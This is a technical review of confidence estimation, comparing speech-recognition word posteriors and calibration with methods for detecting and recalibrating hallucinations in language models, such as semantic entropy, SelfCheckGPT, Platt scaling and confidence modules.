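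Their main alternative was the entropy of the output distribution, which they estimated from several hypotheses and corrected for length. They used an ensemble of separately trained models because disagreement between the models shows how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. The rest comes from the task itself, as when a recording is ambiguous.

Malinin and Gales took the hypotheses from the recogniser's ordinary search and gave hypothesis $b$ the weight

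$$\pi_b = \frac{P_b^{1/T}}{\sum_k P_k^{1/T}}$$

where $P_b$ is its probability and $T$ is a temperature. Two hypotheses with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 get weights of 0.90 and 0.10 at $T = 1$, but 0.75 and 0.25 at $T = 2$. The exponent works much like the small power that the Aachen group applied to acoustic scores in 2001, in that it stops one hypothesis from taking nearly all the weight.

Kuhn and colleagues used a single-model version of this entropy as a baseline and criticised it for treating paraphrases as different answers. This is the documented link between speech confidence and semantic entropy. The grouping step has a different origin. It treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, a definition with a long history in linguistics. Grouping resembles pooling word posteriors, probably because the two fields found similar solutions independently.

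Gales's group also studied hallucinations directly. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and sampled 20 more passages for each prompt. They scored each sentence of the original passages by how well the samples supported it, on the theory that learned facts recur across samples while made-up details vary. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose probabilities are unavailable.

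The study compared five ways of measuring how well sampled answers support a sentence. The first used an entailment classifier to estimate the chance that a sample contradicts the sentence, and the second asked a language model whether the sample supports it. The third generated multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checked whether the samples led to the same answers. The fourth compared the sentence with those in the samples, using numerical representations of their words. The fifth built an n-gram model, the kind of language model used in older speech recognisers, from the 20 samples and used it to calculate the sentence's probability.

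SelfCheckGPT had considerably higher PR-AUC than GPT-3's own token probabilities, but those probabilities were already informative. Their PR-AUC for finding false sentences was 0.83, only 0.10 above chance, because 73% of the sentences contained errors. For finding accurate sentences, their PR-AUC was 0.54, against a chance level of 0.27.

One successor, *SelfCheck-Eval* (2026), includes a module that pools single words. It counts how often each word occurs in the samples and adds together the probabilities of words with very similar Word2Vec vectors, which are numerical representations learned from the contexts in which words appear. This lets synonyms count as agreement, but words that appear in similar contexts can also be opposites or rival answers, and pooling those would hide the disagreement the method is meant to detect.

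Long answers cause a further problem because two biographies may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and computed semantic entropy on new answers to those questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method outperformed asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

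### Where pooling helps

In speech recognition, pooling improved the confidence scores on all five corpora. The evidence for language models is more mixed, and the results seem to depend largely on how long the answers are.

Semantic entropy had a clear advantage when answers were a sentence long. Farquhar and colleagues tested 30 combinations of models and question sets and found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignored meaning. Those models date from 2023, but a later comparison by Kang and colleagues gave similar values on trivia questions, 0.799 for Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and 0.813 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

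Grouping by meaning adds almost nothing when answers are very short. In *The First Token Knows*, Gabriel and Wang (2026) told three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions in as few words as possible. Semantic agreement had an average AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.791 for exact string agreement. The researchers removed capitals, punctuation and articles before comparing the strings, which already merges many variants, and a short answer like "Jane Austen" has few others.

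Ten sampled long answers can easily have ten different wordings. The entropy over exact wordings would then be 2.30 nats whether or not the model could answer the question reliably. Word posteriors had the same problem in machine translation.

Mistakes in grouping limit the gain. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when a television company launched its digital service. Some samples gave only the year and others the full date. These answers were compatible, but the method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a likely hallucination. Other methods use degrees of similarity instead of strict groups, but they haven't been clearly better. One of them, kernel language entropy, had an AUROC of 0.792 on LLaMA-3's trivia answers in Kang and colleagues' comparison, slightly below semantic entropy.

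### One probability or a combination

The second speech finding was that a good posterior left little for other measures of disagreement to add. Gabriel and Wang's main experiment tests a similar idea on language models. They took the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens at the start of the answer and computed

$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. If the model splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two first tokens, $H$ is 0.61 and the score is about 0.87.

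The first-token score needs only one answer, whereas semantic agreement needed that answer plus ten samples and a classifier. The first-token score had a slightly higher average AUROC, 0.820 against 0.793. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, so it is safer to conclude that the two methods were about equally good. A regression that combined them improved AUROC by only 0.021 over the first-token score.

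The small gain makes sense because both scores describe the same probability distribution. Sampling estimates how the model spreads probability over answers, and for short answers the first token's probabilities already show much of that spread. The first-token score is unlikely to work as well for full sentences, where the first token may be "The".

Combining more kinds of score hasn't produced a large gain either. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) built an ensemble of detectors, a weighted average whose weights they tuned on graded answers. Its components included agreement among 15 samples, token probabilities and the verdicts of language models acting as judges. The table below reports F1, which combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold, for answers from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Correct answers count as positives.

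| Question set | Best single score | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA, common-sense multiple choice | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| NQ-Open, search-engine questions | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| AI2-ARC, science multiple choice | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| PopQA, facts about named entities | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| SVAMP, short arithmetic problems | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The ensemble beat the best single score on only one set. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensemble, because the best single score differed between sets and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to pick. For example, the lowest token probability in an answer ranked answers very well on NQ-Open but poorly on GSM8K. An ensemble gives some protection against a bad choice, but tuning it requires graded answers, which a developer could instead use to choose the best single score.

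F1 can also be high on an easy dataset even if the method doesn't detect errors well. Gemini answered about 70% of the SVAMP problems correctly, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.82, not far below the ensemble's 0.88. On NQ-Open, where 28% of answers were correct, accepting every answer would give only 0.44.

Larger gains might come from a different kind of information, like the features from outside the word graph in Kemp and Schaaf's speech experiment. Bouchard and Chauhan's judges were a weak source of such information. On SVAMP, the better judge had an F1 of 0.60, well below the F1 from accepting every answer. Newer models may judge better. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence in its trivia answers had an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.813 for semantic entropy.

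### Falsehoods that every sample repeats

If all ten samples contain the same false answer, semantic entropy is 0, just as a wrong word on every path of a word graph has a posterior of 1. Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes confabulations as answers that tend to conflict across repeated samples. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Gabriel and Wang likewise do not expect their first-token score to catch false answers with a high model probability.

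In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked each model the same trivia questions six times and kept those it answered correctly every time. They then asked those questions again with different instructions, such as a request for a clear and factually accurate answer, and the model got some of them wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox after it was told to be truthful and accurate.

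Across the models and instructions, 4% to 14% of the answers to known questions became wrong. The researchers counted an error as certain if its confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors were certain, depending on the model, the dataset and the confidence measure. The results for Mistral-7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, are an example.

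| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly all six times | 64.6% | 31.1% |
| Share of these answered wrongly after the change | 4.9% | 9.2% |
| Share of those errors held with certainty, by semantic entropy | 11% | 20% |
| The same, by probability of the first token | 18% | 40% |

Of 1,000 Natural Questions items, the model could answer about 311 correctly before the change and would get about 28 of those wrong after it. Roughly 6 of those errors would count as certain by semantic entropy and 11 by first-token probability. Errors made with certainty would therefore affect perhaps 1% of all the questions, and the upper figure of 43% is not the share of all hallucinations that confidence scores miss.

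The number of confidently repeated falsehoods may be much higher, because Simhi and colleagues left out questions that the model never answered correctly. For Mistral-7B, these were 642 of the 1,000 Natural Questions items (64%). Some of the wrong answers to these questions must vary between samples, but others may be the same every time. If the model repeated one falsehood with certainty on one in twenty of these items, that would add 32 undetected errors. The study doesn't give the actual share, and its largest model had 27 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how common such errors are in the strongest models of 2026.

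Any threshold on an imperfect score lets some errors through. Simhi and colleagues tested whether high-certainty errors are just chance cases of this by comparing the errors that appeared under different sets of instructions. On Natural Questions, with semantic entropy as the measure, high-certainty errors overlapped by 13% to 27% between sets, compared with 4% to 10% for random selections of the same number of errors. High-certainty errors therefore recur more often than chance would predict, although most still depend on the instructions.

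The model answered all of these questions correctly under the first prompt, so comparing answers across prompts could expose errors that repeated sampling from one prompt misses. A similar method, Self-Detection, rephrases each question five times and measures the entropy over the answers. In Kang and colleagues' comparison, it did slightly worse than semantic entropy on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.780 against 0.799 on LLaMA-3. That result covers all errors together, so rephrasing could still help detect errors the model makes with certainty.

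Simhi and colleagues found that having a model refuse to answer when its confidence was low worked well on hallucinations in general but poorly on those the model produced with high confidence. Probes, which read the model's internal activations, lost much less of their effectiveness on these. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, made the problem worse. About 20% of the raw Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had one of at least 0.9.

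### No recording to contradict the model

Shared errors may be a bigger problem for answers from memory than for speech recognition. Suppose an older recogniser's language model favours "seven" over "eleven" by 9 to 1, but the caller said "eleven" and the sound favours it by 6 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 6, so the recogniser still chooses "seven", but the recording has lowered the posterior from 0.9 to 0.6, making the word look doubtful.

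When a model answers a question from memory and its training has given a false answer a probability of 0.95, nothing in the input will reduce that probability.

Drawing more samples doesn't solve this. Denser word graphs helped because they restored alternatives that the search had discarded, but more samples only give a more accurate estimate of the model's own probabilities. If the model assigns probability 0.95 to the false answer and 0.05 to the right one, semantic entropy settles at about 0.20 nats, which is low enough for the false answer to pass as reliable.

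A summary can be checked against its source document, much as a transcript can be checked against the audio. Pointwise mutual information, one of the scores in Kang and colleagues' survey, compares each token's probability with and without the source. If the document hardly changes the probability of a name in the summary, the name may have come from the model's memory.

The argument has limits, because a recording is weak evidence when two words sound alike, and a language model may have seen a fact so often that its memory of it is very reliable. Testing the argument would require comparing how many errors occur without any disagreement in each kind of system, at similar overall error rates. When a language model answers from memory, the missing evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a search engine or a person who knows the subject.

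## Recalibrating the scores of a system that cannot be changed

A company that buys speech recognition as a service can't make the word graph denser or retrain the model, and it may receive only the recognised words and a confidence score for each. To improve the scores in this situation, Yu, Li and Deng of Microsoft added a separate model after recognition in *Calibration of Confidence Measures In Speech Recognition* (2011). This model learns from labelled examples to convert the recogniser's scores into better ones. Developers who can reach a language model only through a provider's interface are now in a similar position, and they often use simpler versions of this method.

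### Fitting the correction to one application

The same confidence score from a speech recogniser can mean different things in different applications. Almost every request to a voice-dialling service begins with "call", so a "call" with a mediocre score is probably right. In a voicemail message, a "call" with the same score may well be a misrecognised "Paul". Correcting the scores therefore requires labelled examples from the application itself. Yu and colleagues described calibration as a way of adapting the confidence measure to the application.

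They tried three models for the conversion: a neural network, a deep belief network (an early type of deep neural network) and a maximum entropy model with distribution constraints. The important inputs were the generic score, the distribution of words in the application and a "rule coverage ratio", which relates to how much of an utterance the application's grammar rules cover.

A maximum entropy model matches chosen statistics of its training data and otherwise keeps its probabilities as even as possible. When the only labels are right and wrong, this produces a logistic regression, where weighted features add up to the logarithm of the odds that a word is right. An ordinary constraint matches only the average raw score of the right words. The score then has a single weight, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect on the log odds as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. A distribution constraint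 matches the whole spread of scores, which lets the weight vary with the score and the model learn a curve. In simplified form, a word $w$ with raw score $s$ gets the confidence

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma\big(\lambda(s) + \mu_w + \nu\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learned curve, $\mu_w$ is an adjustment for the word and $\nu$ is an adjustment for its context.

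Suppose "call" and "Paul" both have a raw score of 0.6, and $\lambda(0.6)$ is 0.4. If the voice-dialling data give adjustments of 1.6 for "call" and −1.2 for "Paul", and the context adds nothing, their confidences become 0.88 and 0.31.

A companion conference paper, *Word Confidence Calibration Using A Maximum Entropy Model*, tested this model with a small calibration set and no information from the recogniser beyond the words and their scores. It reports these relative reductions:

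| Data | Mean squared error | Logarithmic penalty | EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voicemail transcription | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| Command and control | 35% | 45% | 35% |

The mean squared error, also called the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label of 1 or 0. Like the logarithmic penalty, it improves when either calibration or ranking does. The voicemail reduction would lower an EER of 20% to 15.4%, and the command reduction would lower it to 13%. Since EER depends only on ranking, the model did more than rescale the scores. It could change how words ranked because its input included each word's identity and context.

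### Why a monotonic correction cannot change the ranking

Most corrections in use today take only the confidence score as input. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of a confidence by a constant $T$, and Platt scaling multiplies them by $a$ and adds $b$:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right), \qquad g_{a,b}(s) = \sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

With a temperature of 2, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.55. Developers choose the constants that give the lowest penalty on labelled examples. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any curve that never goes down.

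Temperature scaling preserves the order of the scores, and so does Platt scaling if $a$ is positive. A right answer that scored above a wrong one still does after the correction, so AUROC can't change, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. EER and PR-AUC don't change either, because any threshold $t$ on the old scores separates the outputs exactly as $g(t)$ does on the new ones.

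In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, state their confidence in their answers to difficult questions, then corrected the stated values. They also trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to read the question and the answer and estimate whether the answer was right.

| Confidence in 1,953 answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the model | 0.610 | 0.299 |
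| Stated, after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 |
| Stated, after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 |
| Estimated by Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.107 |

Platt scaling removed almost 90% of the calibration error but did not change the ranking, which was still poor. Isotonic regression raised AUROC a little, probably because it gives some neighbouring scores the same value, which helps if those scores were in the wrong order. Pinocchio had a higher ECE than the recalibrated scores but was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, because it had information that the stated confidence lacked.

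Temperature scaling can change how tokens rank by confidence if it is applied to a network's full list of token probabilities rather than to a finished confidence score. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out that dividing every token's logit (its score before the softmax) by the same constant keeps the candidates for one position in order. But tokens at different positions can change order. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.60 and its only alternative has 0.40, while a token at another position has 0.62 and 38 alternatives at 0.01 each. At a temperature of 2, the first token falls to 0.55 and the second to 0.17. The second falls further because all 38 of its alternatives gain probability. A temperature that varies from token to token can also change the order.

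### Choosing between recognisers by confidence

Calibration can also change a ranking that mixes scores from different systems. If one recogniser's confidence scores are too high and another's are not, correcting each system separately can change how their outputs rank against each other, even if the order within each system stays the same.

Jeon, Jordan and Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *On Modeling ASR Word Confidence*, tested this at Apple with nine English recognisers that Siri had used at different times. For each recogniser, they trained a neural network to estimate the confidence of its words. They then combined the recognisers by running all of them on a recording and keeping the transcript with the highest average word confidence.

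If the confidences were true probabilities, the rule could not do worse than the best single recogniser, on average. Let $C_k$ be recogniser $k$'s confidence in its result. Its expected accuracy is then $E[C_k]$, and that of the combination is

$$E[\max(C_1, \ldots, C_n)] \geq E[C_k] \quad \text{for every } k$$

because the largest of several numbers is never below any one of them. The guarantee disappears if the scores are wrong. If recogniser A always states 0.9 but is right 70% of the time, and B states 0.8 and is right 80% of the time, the rule always picks A and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy.

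Nine recognisers allow 502 combinations of two or more. With the raw confidences, the combined system had a higher word error rate than its best member in 392 of them (78.1%). With calibrated confidences, it beat its best member in all 502. Yet the raw scores were better on the usual measures than posteriors from the forward-backward algorithm, with an equal error rate of 3.42% against 4.23% and a normalised cross entropy of 0.868 against 0.621.

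To calibrate a score $y$, Jeon and colleagues estimated how common it was among right words and among wrong words in the training data, then applied Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{right} \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{p(y \mid \text{right})\,P(\text{right}) + p(y \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}$$

This formula can assign a lower probability to a higher score, so it can correct a range of scores where the recogniser is less reliable than it is at slightly lower scores.

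The improvements were consistent but small in the examples that Jeon and colleagues list:

| Recognisers combined | Best single word error rate | Raw confidence | Calibrated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 7 | 6.84% | 7.24% | 6.80% |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 | 4.76% | 4.39% | 4.63% |
| 1, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 4.76% | 5.33% | 4.61% |

In the second combination, the raw scores worked better than the calibrated ones, so calibration mainly made the outcome predictable. The 502 results come from the same nine recognisers and 38,110 test recordings, so they amount to far fewer than 502 independent confirmations. The principle should apply to a service that asks several language models each question and keeps the most confident answer.

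### Whisper in heavy noise

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, applied temperature scaling to Whisper, OpenAI's end-to-end recogniser. They added noise to recordings at signal-to-noise ratios from +10 to −18 decibels. At 0 decibels speech and noise are equally strong, and at −10 the noise has ten times the power of the speech. In the noisiest recordings, from −18 to −15 decibels, 22.4% of Whisper's tokens were wrong but had a softmax probability of at least 0.7.

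Lowering every confidence score would make the accurate ones too low. Huo and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to flag tokens that were probably overconfident errors, and a second network to choose a temperature for each flagged token. The temperature was always above 1, so it could only flatten the probabilities. Both networks used the token's identity and position, the probabilities of competing tokens and a summary of the first three seconds of sound. The classifier caught about 70% of the overconfident errors, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident errors.

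These are the results from −18 to −5 decibels:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| NCE | 0.064 | 0.192 |
| Tokens wrong with a confidence above 0.7 | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| EER | 28.8% | 27.8% |

Calibration improved greatly, but ranking hardly improved. At the equal-error threshold, a detector would still miss more than a quarter of the wrong tokens and flag more than a quarter of the correct ones. Using a separate temperature for each noise level gave a slightly better EER of 27.4%, but reduced ECE only to 0.082.

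The test was also favourable in two ways. The training and test recordings came from different collections, but Huo and colleagues made the noise for both in the same way, using speech-shaped noise that rises and falls like a voice. They also removed obvious hallucinations before measuring confidence, using signs such as a low average log-probability. The results therefore leave out Whisper's invented sentences, the recognition errors most like a chatbot's hallucinations.

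The correction worked better at some volumes than at others, even with the same kind of noise. Huo and colleagues trained it only on recordings from −18 to −5 decibels.

| Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | ECE before | ECE after | NCE before | NCE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 0 to 5 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| −5 to 0 | 0.038 | 0.076 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| −10 to −5 | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
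| −15 to −10 | 0.112 | 0.061 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| −18 to −15 | 0.240 | 0.135 | −0.89 | −0.05 |

Between −5 and 0 decibels, just outside the training range, ECE doubled. Whisper makes fewer overconfident errors at these levels, so the classifier probably flagged many correct tokens, and the second network then needlessly lowered their confidence.

### Turning hallucination scores into probabilities

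Language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, according to *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), but reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can undo this. Many hallucination scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities, so a user can't tell from a value of 0.61 nats how likely the answer is to be right.

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2025) compares four ways of converting such scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Linear scaling stretches the range of scores to fit. Quantile scaling replaces a score with its rank among earlier scores, so 0.8 means that the output is more certain than 80% of earlier outputs, not that it has an 80% chance of being right. Only the other two methods use information about which outputs were good. Binning assigns each range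 of scores the average quality of its calibration outputs, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve to the same data.

Binning and isotonic regression gave clearly better calibrated confidences for almost every hallucination score. Ranking stayed about the same after linear scaling, quantile scaling and isotonic regression, as expected of monotonic corrections. Binning can reorder outputs, because those in a more certain bin may happen to have lower average quality, so Vashurin and colleagues recommend isotonic regression.

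They fitted the conversions on examples pooled from question answering, translation and summarisation, and tested them on other examples from the same pool. These tests are weak evidence of how well the conversions would work on an unfamiliar task, and a pooled correction may not suit every task in the pool. For example, if answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 90% of the time on trivia and 50% on mathematics, they are right 70% of the time in an equal mixture of the two, so they look perfectly calibrated there.

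One remedy is to recalibrate the scores separately for different groups of questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) compares grouping by the question's topic with grouping by the model's written reasoning. When a 31-billion-parameter model labelled the reasoning, grouping by reasoning instead of topic lowered the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.164 on TriviaQA but raised it from 0.114 to 0.125 on PopQA, so neither grouping was better on both datasets.

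When the calibration data match the task, simple corrections work well and need few labels. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B got only 35% of the GSMHard problems right, yet the average probability of its answer tokens was so high that the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.622. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to 0.064. Fifty labelled examples were often enough for a large improvement.

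Which correction is used matters less than whether it is flexible enough. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), Platt scaling, binning and isotonic regression differed in ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. Temperature scaling moves confidences towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so it can't correct the scores of a model that is right 30% of the time when its confidence is 0.8.

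### Using a calibration on another task

Ma and colleagues also applied corrections fitted on one set of problems to another set without changing them. GSMHard's problems are harder than GSM8K's. Negative numbers in the table mean that ECE improved compared with no correction.

| Model | Fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
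| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | GSMHard | −0.034 | −0.054 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSMHard | GSM8K | +0.242 | −0.011 |

The difference in Llama's accuracy on the two datasets explains most of the asymmetry. Llama got 82% of the problems right on GSM8K and 35% on GSMHard, but its raw confidence was close to 1 on both. A correction learned on GSM8K lowers that confidence to around 0.8, which is still too high for GSMHard but closer than before. A correction learned on GSMHard lowers it much further, which makes Llama badly underconfident on GSM8K.

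Corrections also depend on the model. Qwen's answers to GSM8K needed a temperature of 3.9, and Llama's needed 1.8. When Ma and colleagues applied Qwen's temperature to Llama, Llama's ECE rose by 0.658 to about 0.82, the same as its accuracy. This would happen if nearly all of Llama's confidences had fallen to zero.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that Platt scaling fitted on one dataset can help on another if the model is miscalibrated in the same direction on both, and that scores based on semantic uncertainty transferred best. But Llama was overconfident on both sets of mathematics problems, and scaling fitted on GSMHard still did harm on the other set, so the size of the miscalibration on each set matters as well as its direction.

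Afrin and Shihab ran the largest test of such transfers, on language models that judge other models' answers. They made 1,176 transfers across thirteen judges and eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and code. The table covers the 448 transfers in their main experiment, which used eight small judges with an average raw Brier score of 0.414.

| Correction | Fitted on | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
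|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling is less flexible than Platt scaling, which is an advantage here. Platt scaling has a constant $b$ that can be fitted to the accuracy on the original task, which may be wrong for the new one. In a fifth of the fits, $a$, the multiplier on the score, fell almost to zero, so every answer got nearly the same confidence.

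Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the Brier score by an average of 0.018 for four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and by 0.052 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest judge. Fitting it on 16 answers from the new task instead improved Claude's score by 0.052. The individual results are noisy because each transfer had only 24 test answers, and one strong judge is not enough to establish that better judges gain less from scaling fitted on another task.

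Unlabelled examples from the new task can't guarantee good calibration. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary tasks that have identical questions, answers and scores, but 25% of the answers are right in one and 75% in the other. Without labels, any method must give both tasks the same confidence, which will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Even the difference in accuracy between two tasks is a poor predictor of the effect of Platt scaling. In their main experiment, the correlation was only 0.25, and it fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

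The practical solution is to label some examples for each new task or model. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) fits a new temperature for every combination of model and dataset and calls recalibration "a necessity". Hayes and colleagues needed about 100 labelled answers when they applied Pinocchio to four open models that were not used in its training. Before recalibration, it ranked these models' answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.83, but its ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Isotonic regression reduced the ECE to between 0.05 and 0.06.

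Developers have to choose the threshold again after recalibrating, even though the ranking of answers hasn't changed. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 both before and after recalibrating. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, and the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. Fixed thresholds can fail in the same way on speech language models, which take audio as input.

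## Overconfident end-to-end recognisers and the trained confidence module

Recalibrating a score helps little if the score contains little information about errors. Speech researchers faced this problem around 2020, as end-to-end recognisers replaced the systems that had produced word graphs. One solution was the confidence module, a small network that uses a recogniser's internal state to estimate whether each token is right.

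### Why the word graph disappeared

Like a language model, an end-to-end recogniser can't build a compact word graph because each token depends on all the earlier ones. The search has to keep "I'd like to leave at" and "I would like to leave at" separate, so the alternatives form a tree whose branches never rejoin. With ten doubtful places and two candidates for each, a word graph needs 20 links, while a tree needs 1,024 complete branches.

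The search keeps too few of these branches to give good word posteriors, so researchers used the softmax probability of each token instead. In their 2020 study of attention-based recognisers, Li and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust this probability. The network always receives the correct earlier tokens during training, so its probabilities may be unreliable after it has made a mistake. Very large and deep networks can also be poorly calibrated.

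One study compared an older recogniser with an end-to-end one, both trained on the same 100 hours of audiobooks and both with word error rates of 7% to 8%. It then measured the error rates on only the utterances with confidence above a threshold. As the threshold rose, the older system's error rate fell steadily, but the end-to-end system's jumped at high thresholds. Some of the end-to-end system's most confident transcripts were therefore among its worst, and a developer who selected training data by confidence would have picked them.

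### Changes that improve accuracy but not confidence

Developers use several techniques to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. Li and colleagues removed five of them one at a time and measured the effect on the softmax probabilities. In the table, the first number in each cell is for clean recordings and the second is for harder ones. AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, with correct tokens as positives.

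| Recogniser | Word error rate | AUC | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five techniques | 7.5% / 21.6% | 0.976 / 0.912 | −0.195 / 0.131 |
| Without label smoothing | 10.6% / 24.6% | 0.985 / 0.950 | 0.106 / −0.131 |
| Without weight noise | 12.9% / 25.8% | 0.978 / 0.925 | −0.459 / −0.012 |
| Without masking of the input | 10.8% / 34.3% | 0.952 / 0.911 | 0.012 / 0.160 |

During training, label smoothing takes a share of the correct token's target probability of 1, here 0.2, and spreads it evenly over the whole vocabulary. With 16,000 tokens, the correct token's target is then almost exactly 0.8.

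Removing label smoothing made the recogniser less accurate but improved the ranking of its tokens. Since more errors normally lower this kind of AUC, the improvement is probably larger than it looks.

Smoothing gave a negative NCE on clean speech and a positive one on harder speech, and removing it reversed the signs. A target of 0.8 is too low for clean speech, where well over 90% of tokens are correct, but about right for the harder recordings, which may explain these results.

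Adding a separate language model to the search reduced word errors but made the confidence scores less accurate. The word error rate fell from 7.5% to 6.8% on clean speech and from 21.6% to 19.8% on harder speech. The softmax scores for whole words still ranked words about as well as before, since their AUC hardly changed, but their NCE fell from 0.269 to 0.103 on clean speech and from 0.195 to 0.109 on harder speech. These NCE values were measured after recalibration on held-out recordings, so a simple correction didn't reverse the drop.

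### How the confidence module works

Li and colleagues wanted to keep the techniques that reduced errors, so they left the recogniser unchanged and trained a confidence module on top of it. For each token $y_t$, the module computes

$$p_t = \sigma\big(\mathrm{FC}(a_t, d_t, e(y_t))\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the attention mechanism's summary of the relevant sound, $d_t$ is the decoder's internal state and $e(y_t)$ is a list of numbers that represents the token. FC is one fully connected layer with 256 units, and $\sigma$ turns its result into a confidence between 0 and 1. The module has about 0.7 million parameters, or 0.4% of the recogniser's 184 million.

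The module trains on the recogniser's eight best hypotheses for each recording, with the label $c_t = 1$ for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. It learns by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c_t \ln p_t + (1-c_t)\ln(1-p_t)\big)$$

over the $T$ tokens of each hypothesis. This is the same average penalty that NCE uses, so training directly targets that metric.

A recogniser makes few mistakes on the recordings it was trained on, so the confidence module has few errors to learn from. Li and colleagues therefore hid more stretches of the input while training the module, up to ten per recording instead of two, to make the recogniser fail more often.

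For whole words, the module's score is the average over the word's tokens. The results below are again for clean and harder recordings.

| Word confidence | AUC | NCE, raw | NCE, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 0.981 / 0.927 | −0.180 / 0.139 | 0.269 / 0.195 |
| Confidence module | 0.990 / 0.962 | 0.192 / 0.039 | 0.350 / 0.270 |

The module closed nearly half of the remaining gap to the maximum AUC of 1 on both sets. It also removed the jump in errors at high thresholds. But on the harder recordings, its raw scores had a worse NCE than softmax, so it needed recalibration as well. Adding the language model lowered the module's recalibrated NCE on clean speech only from 0.350 to 0.337, perhaps partly because the module also received the language model's probability for each token.

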